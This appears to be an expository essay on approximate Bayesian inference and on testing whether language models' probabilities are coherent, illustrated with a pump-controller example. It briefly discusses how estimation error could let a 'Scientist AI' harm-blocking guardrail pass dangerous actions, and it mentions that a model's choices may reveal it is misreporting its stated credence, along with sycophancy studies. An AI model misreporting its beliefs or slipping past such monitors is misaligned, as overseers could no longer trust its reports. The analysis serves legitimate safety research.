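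Exact posteriors can also be infeasible to compute when there are only finitely many histories. Suppose the pump has 50 sensors with two readings each. The valve and sensors together have 2⁵¹ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. If the sensors' errors are independent given the valve's condition, 101 numbers are enough to specify the probabilities of all these combinations: the prior for a crack and two error rates per sensor. A Bayesian network is a graph that records such independence assumptions. These assumptions alone usually don't make large problems manageable, so designers also approximate the posterior.

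Sampling generates many histories from the model and counts those that fit the evidence. Of 1,000 simulated pump histories, about 170 include an alarm, and the share of these that also include a crack estimates the posterior of 0.47 with a standard error of about 0.04. The method works less well for rare events. If an action causes harm with probability 0.001, 1,000 samples will include no harm 37% of the time. Similarly, a hundred theories drawn from the posterior will miss a theory with weight 0.03 about 5% of the time, and that theory may be the one that predicts harm.

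Variational inference instead looks for the best approximation within a simple family of measures. Levine explains why this saves computation. Exact conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence, which is a sum over every hidden state. The variational method chooses the measure q that minimizes

F(q) = the average under q of [log q(z) − log P(evidence, z)],

where z is the hidden state. This equals the relative entropy of q from the true posterior plus a constant, so minimizing it gives the closest member of the family without anyone computing the sum over all states. If the family includes every measure, the result is the exact posterior.

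If the family doesn't contain the true posterior, the best approximation can be badly overconfident. Suppose exactly one of two valves is cracked, each with probability 1/2, and every measure in the family treats the valves as independent. A measure in this family that leaves both valves in doubt gives positive probability to both being cracked and to neither being cracked. The true posterior gives those cases probability 0, which makes the relative entropy infinite. The best approximations are therefore certainty that the first valve is cracked and the second sound, or the reverse. A controller certain that only the first valve is cracked would run the second pump expecting a value of +10, when the expected value under the true posterior is −45.

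Amortized inference does most of the computation during training. A designer generates many pairs of hidden states and readings, and trains a neural network to predict the state from the reading. The expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the network outputs the true posterior, which is 0.024 after "ok" and 0.47 after an alarm. The trained network answers quickly, but training constrains its answers very little for combinations of readings that were rare or absent in the training data.

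All three methods need a model to start from. A designer can write one by hand or train a network to predict what comes next, which gives a learned world model. The learned model's errors then add to those of the inference method.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent their uncertainty explicitly. Developers would train the system to explain events and give their probabilities, rather than to pursue goals or imitate people. It could help with scientific research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

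The proposal would use neural networks as approximate inference machines, trained on an objective whose global optimum gives the desired probabilities. To keep the system from acquiring goals, the proposal would fix the training objective independently of real-world interactions or limit the system to counterfactual questions. The research plan also has to address finite training resources, attacks and unfamiliar inputs during use, and ways agency might emerge without anyone training for it. Another difficulty is extracting what the system has learned in a form people can interpret.

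The paper argues without equations, so it gives no numerical limit on the error of a network that falls short of the optimum. If the guardrail's limit on the probability of harm is 0.05 and the exact posterior probability is 0.06, for example, an estimate of 0.04 lets through an action that should be blocked. The proofs about capped harm probabilities assume exact posteriors, so they don't cover this case.

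### What a language model's probabilities describe

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, as the chain rule does for a history. The model therefore defines a measure on texts that satisfies the probability axioms.

A language model's output distribution is a probability measure on what text comes next, not on whether the valve is cracked. The probability of "yes" after "Is the valve cracked?" and the probability of "yes" after "Is the valve sound?" are conditional on different texts, so the probability axioms don't require them to sum to 1. Training may bring their sum close to 1, but we can only find out how close by experiment.

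Researchers can obtain a model's probability for a claim in at least three ways. They can read the probability of the first token of its answer, ask it to state a number, or train a probe, a small program that estimates the probability from the network's internal activity. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used calibrated probes and found little exact coherence by the standard it tested, which covers conditional statements as well as simple ones. It treats the probes' figures as estimates of how strongly the model's representation supports a claim, so a model need not have a single hidden set of credences for the probes to measure.

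### Do the probabilities add up?

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) put logically linked questions to two models. Jev is a "typed-decision" model, which gives probabilities for set forms of answer, such as yes or no or a choice from a list. Qwen3.8-27B is a language model with publicly available weights. The study measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from summing to 1:

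| Model | Source of the probability | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | its own probability output | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | number stated in words | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | first token | 0.293 |

The difference between the models remained after the study controlled for confidence, how it obtained the probability, double negation, and variation between repeated runs. The same model can also look more than twice as incoherent by one measure as by another, as the two figures for Qwen3.8-27B show.

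Jev's probabilities are not coherent either. For three statements, exactly one of which had to be true, they added up to 1.14, which would leave Jev open to a Dutch book. Dividing each probability by the total would make the three add up to 1, but it would not remove the disagreement that the study found between Jev's yes-or-no probabilities and its choice probabilities.

Deviations of this size can change a decision. After an "ok", the pump controller's credence in a crack should be 0.024, and it should run the pump if that credence is below 0.091. An error of 0.064, if all of it were added to the credence in a crack, would raise the credence to 0.088, and the controller would still run the pump. An error of 0.122 added in the same way would make it stop the pump.

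Another test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a crack, 0.8 to an alarm if there is a crack, and 0.1 to an alarm if there isn't. It should then assign an overall probability of 0.17 to an alarm. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested this law on seven frontier models, using hidden variables that the models had to infer from context, and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain questions, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. A guardrail could therefore use incoherence as a warning even when nobody knows the correct probability, although coherent answers can also be wrong.

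### Do updates follow Bayes' rule?

*BASIL* (2025) describes a way to test updating without knowing the true probabilities. Researchers ask a model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and for its posterior. They compare the stated posterior with the one calculated from the other answers using Bayes' rule. If a model gave the pump's original figures but put the probability of a crack after an alarm at 0.60, its answers would be inconsistent, because the original figures imply 0.47. The framework is meant for studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

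*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between pre-trained models' belief updates and those expected under Bayes' rule. This correlation, called the coherence coefficient, rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906, p < 10⁻⁶). It also rose with scores on common benchmarks, although this relationship was not statistically significant for two of the six. Its relationship with the number of training steps was not statistically significant either. The study tested a limited number of models.

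A model that made every update half as large as it should would still have a perfect correlation, so a high coefficient doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. All the models in the study under-updated. Suppose a pump controller halves every change in its log-odds, starting from a prior of 0.25. After an "ok", its credence in a crack falls to 0.136 instead of 0.069, so the controller stops the pump when it should let it run.

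Updating may also get worse over time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied models playing games against opponents whose strategies they had to infer. If one type of opponent cooperates 90% of the time and another 30%, each act of cooperation should raise the log-odds of the first type by ln 3, or about 1.1, however late in the game it occurs. In the early rounds, the beliefs measured inside the models followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Over long interactions, updating deteriorated and the updates became smaller. A model's stated credence can therefore be a poor guide to the information it has, and a test of only a few rounds may overestimate how well it will learn over a longer game.

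### The martingale test

A sequence of credences is a martingale if the agent's present credence equals the average of its possible next credences, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to what it will observe. This holds when the agent updates by conditionalizing on a partition.

The findings on under-updating are only indirect evidence about this test, because a model can under-update and still pass it. With the usual prior of 0.1, a controller that halved its log-odds updates would move to 0.239 after an alarm and 0.050 after an "ok". Its average credence after a reading would be 0.17 × 0.239 + 0.83 × 0.050 = 0.082, which is below the prior, so it would fail the test. If it instead moved halfway to the correct posterior on the probability scale, the average would still be 0.1 and it would pass.

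Whether a language model's probability is a martingale depends on which probability we track. Its probability that a given sentence will appear at a fixed place in a text is a martingale when the model generates the text, because its measure on texts satisfies the axioms. Its probability that the next reading in a list will be an alarm refers to a different reading each time, so it is a martingale only under further conditions. One sufficient condition is that the model assigns a list of readings the same probability in any order, as the pump controller does when its measure makes the sensor's errors independent given the valve's condition. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same readings in different orders, or by letting it generate further readings and checking whether its average prediction drifts.

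### Do choices match stated credences?

A model could pass all these tests and still fail to use its credences when it acts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* treats the step from beliefs to actions as one that can fail separately. The comparison in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which infers credences from choices, addresses the same step.

Suppose a tester raises the loss from running the pump with a crack until the model stops the pump. If the model says its credence in a crack is 0.1 but switches at a loss of 190 instead of 90, its choices fit a credence of 0.05. The model may be misreporting its credence, or it may be acting on values other than the ones the tester gave it. The tester can't tell which from the switch alone. If the model sometimes chooses at random, the tester also has to repeat the same choice many times to find where the model switches.

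### World models implied by good performance

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem that shows how to use a system's performance to infer what it has learned, without asking it for probabilities. Levine presents it using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for the agent's decisions and utility. An experimenter intervenes on the environment in many ways, such as fixing a variable, flipping it, or hiding some observations, and tells the agent which intervention is in force. The agent responds with a policy. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that affects its utility. When δ is small, the model's error grows in proportion to δ. If δ is 0, the policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities exactly.

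The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose an experimenter cracks the pump's valve with probability α and tells the controller what α is. As α rises, an optimal controller stops running the pump after an "ok" at α = 9/29 and after an alarm at α = 1/81. At each switch, running and stopping have equal value, so an observer who knows the utilities can write

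- after "ok": (20/29) × P(ok | sound) × 10 = (9/29) × P(ok | cracked) × 100
- after an alarm: (80/81) × P(alarm | sound) × 10 = (1/81) × P(alarm | cracked) × 100

For each condition of the valve, the probabilities of "ok" and an alarm sum to 1. The only solution is P(ok | sound) = 0.9 and P(ok | cracked) = 0.2, which are the sensor's true probabilities. If the controller is only approximately optimal, the observer can locate the switches only approximately. Without a sensor, for example, running is worth 10 − 110α, so a controller that may fall short of the optimum by up to 1.1 can switch anywhere within 0.01 of the correct point.

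The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and can query its policy exactly and as often as needed. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that determine its utility, so it doesn't cover a pump that cracks its own valve. It excludes rare cases in which values tie or effects cancel exactly. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each one revealed only a single action sampled from the policy. If the utility function is also unknown, the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and models.

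A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that pursue goals in several steps. If such an agent can handle a large enough family of goals, the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to another can be estimated from its policy. For goals that chain n sub-goals together, the error in each probability is at most proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many sub-goals halve the bound. The result holds even for agents that usually fail.

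These theorems concern what an observer can calculate from a policy. As Levine notes, the first theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the causal model, or whether it represents one at all. A controller could consist of two rules: run after an "ok" if α is below 9/29, and run after an alarm if α is below 1/81. It would perform perfectly in the experiment, and an observer could recover the sensor's error rates from its behavior, even though its program contains neither those rates nor a credence in a crack. If a designer added a routine for answering questions about probabilities, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that its answers agreed with the two rules.
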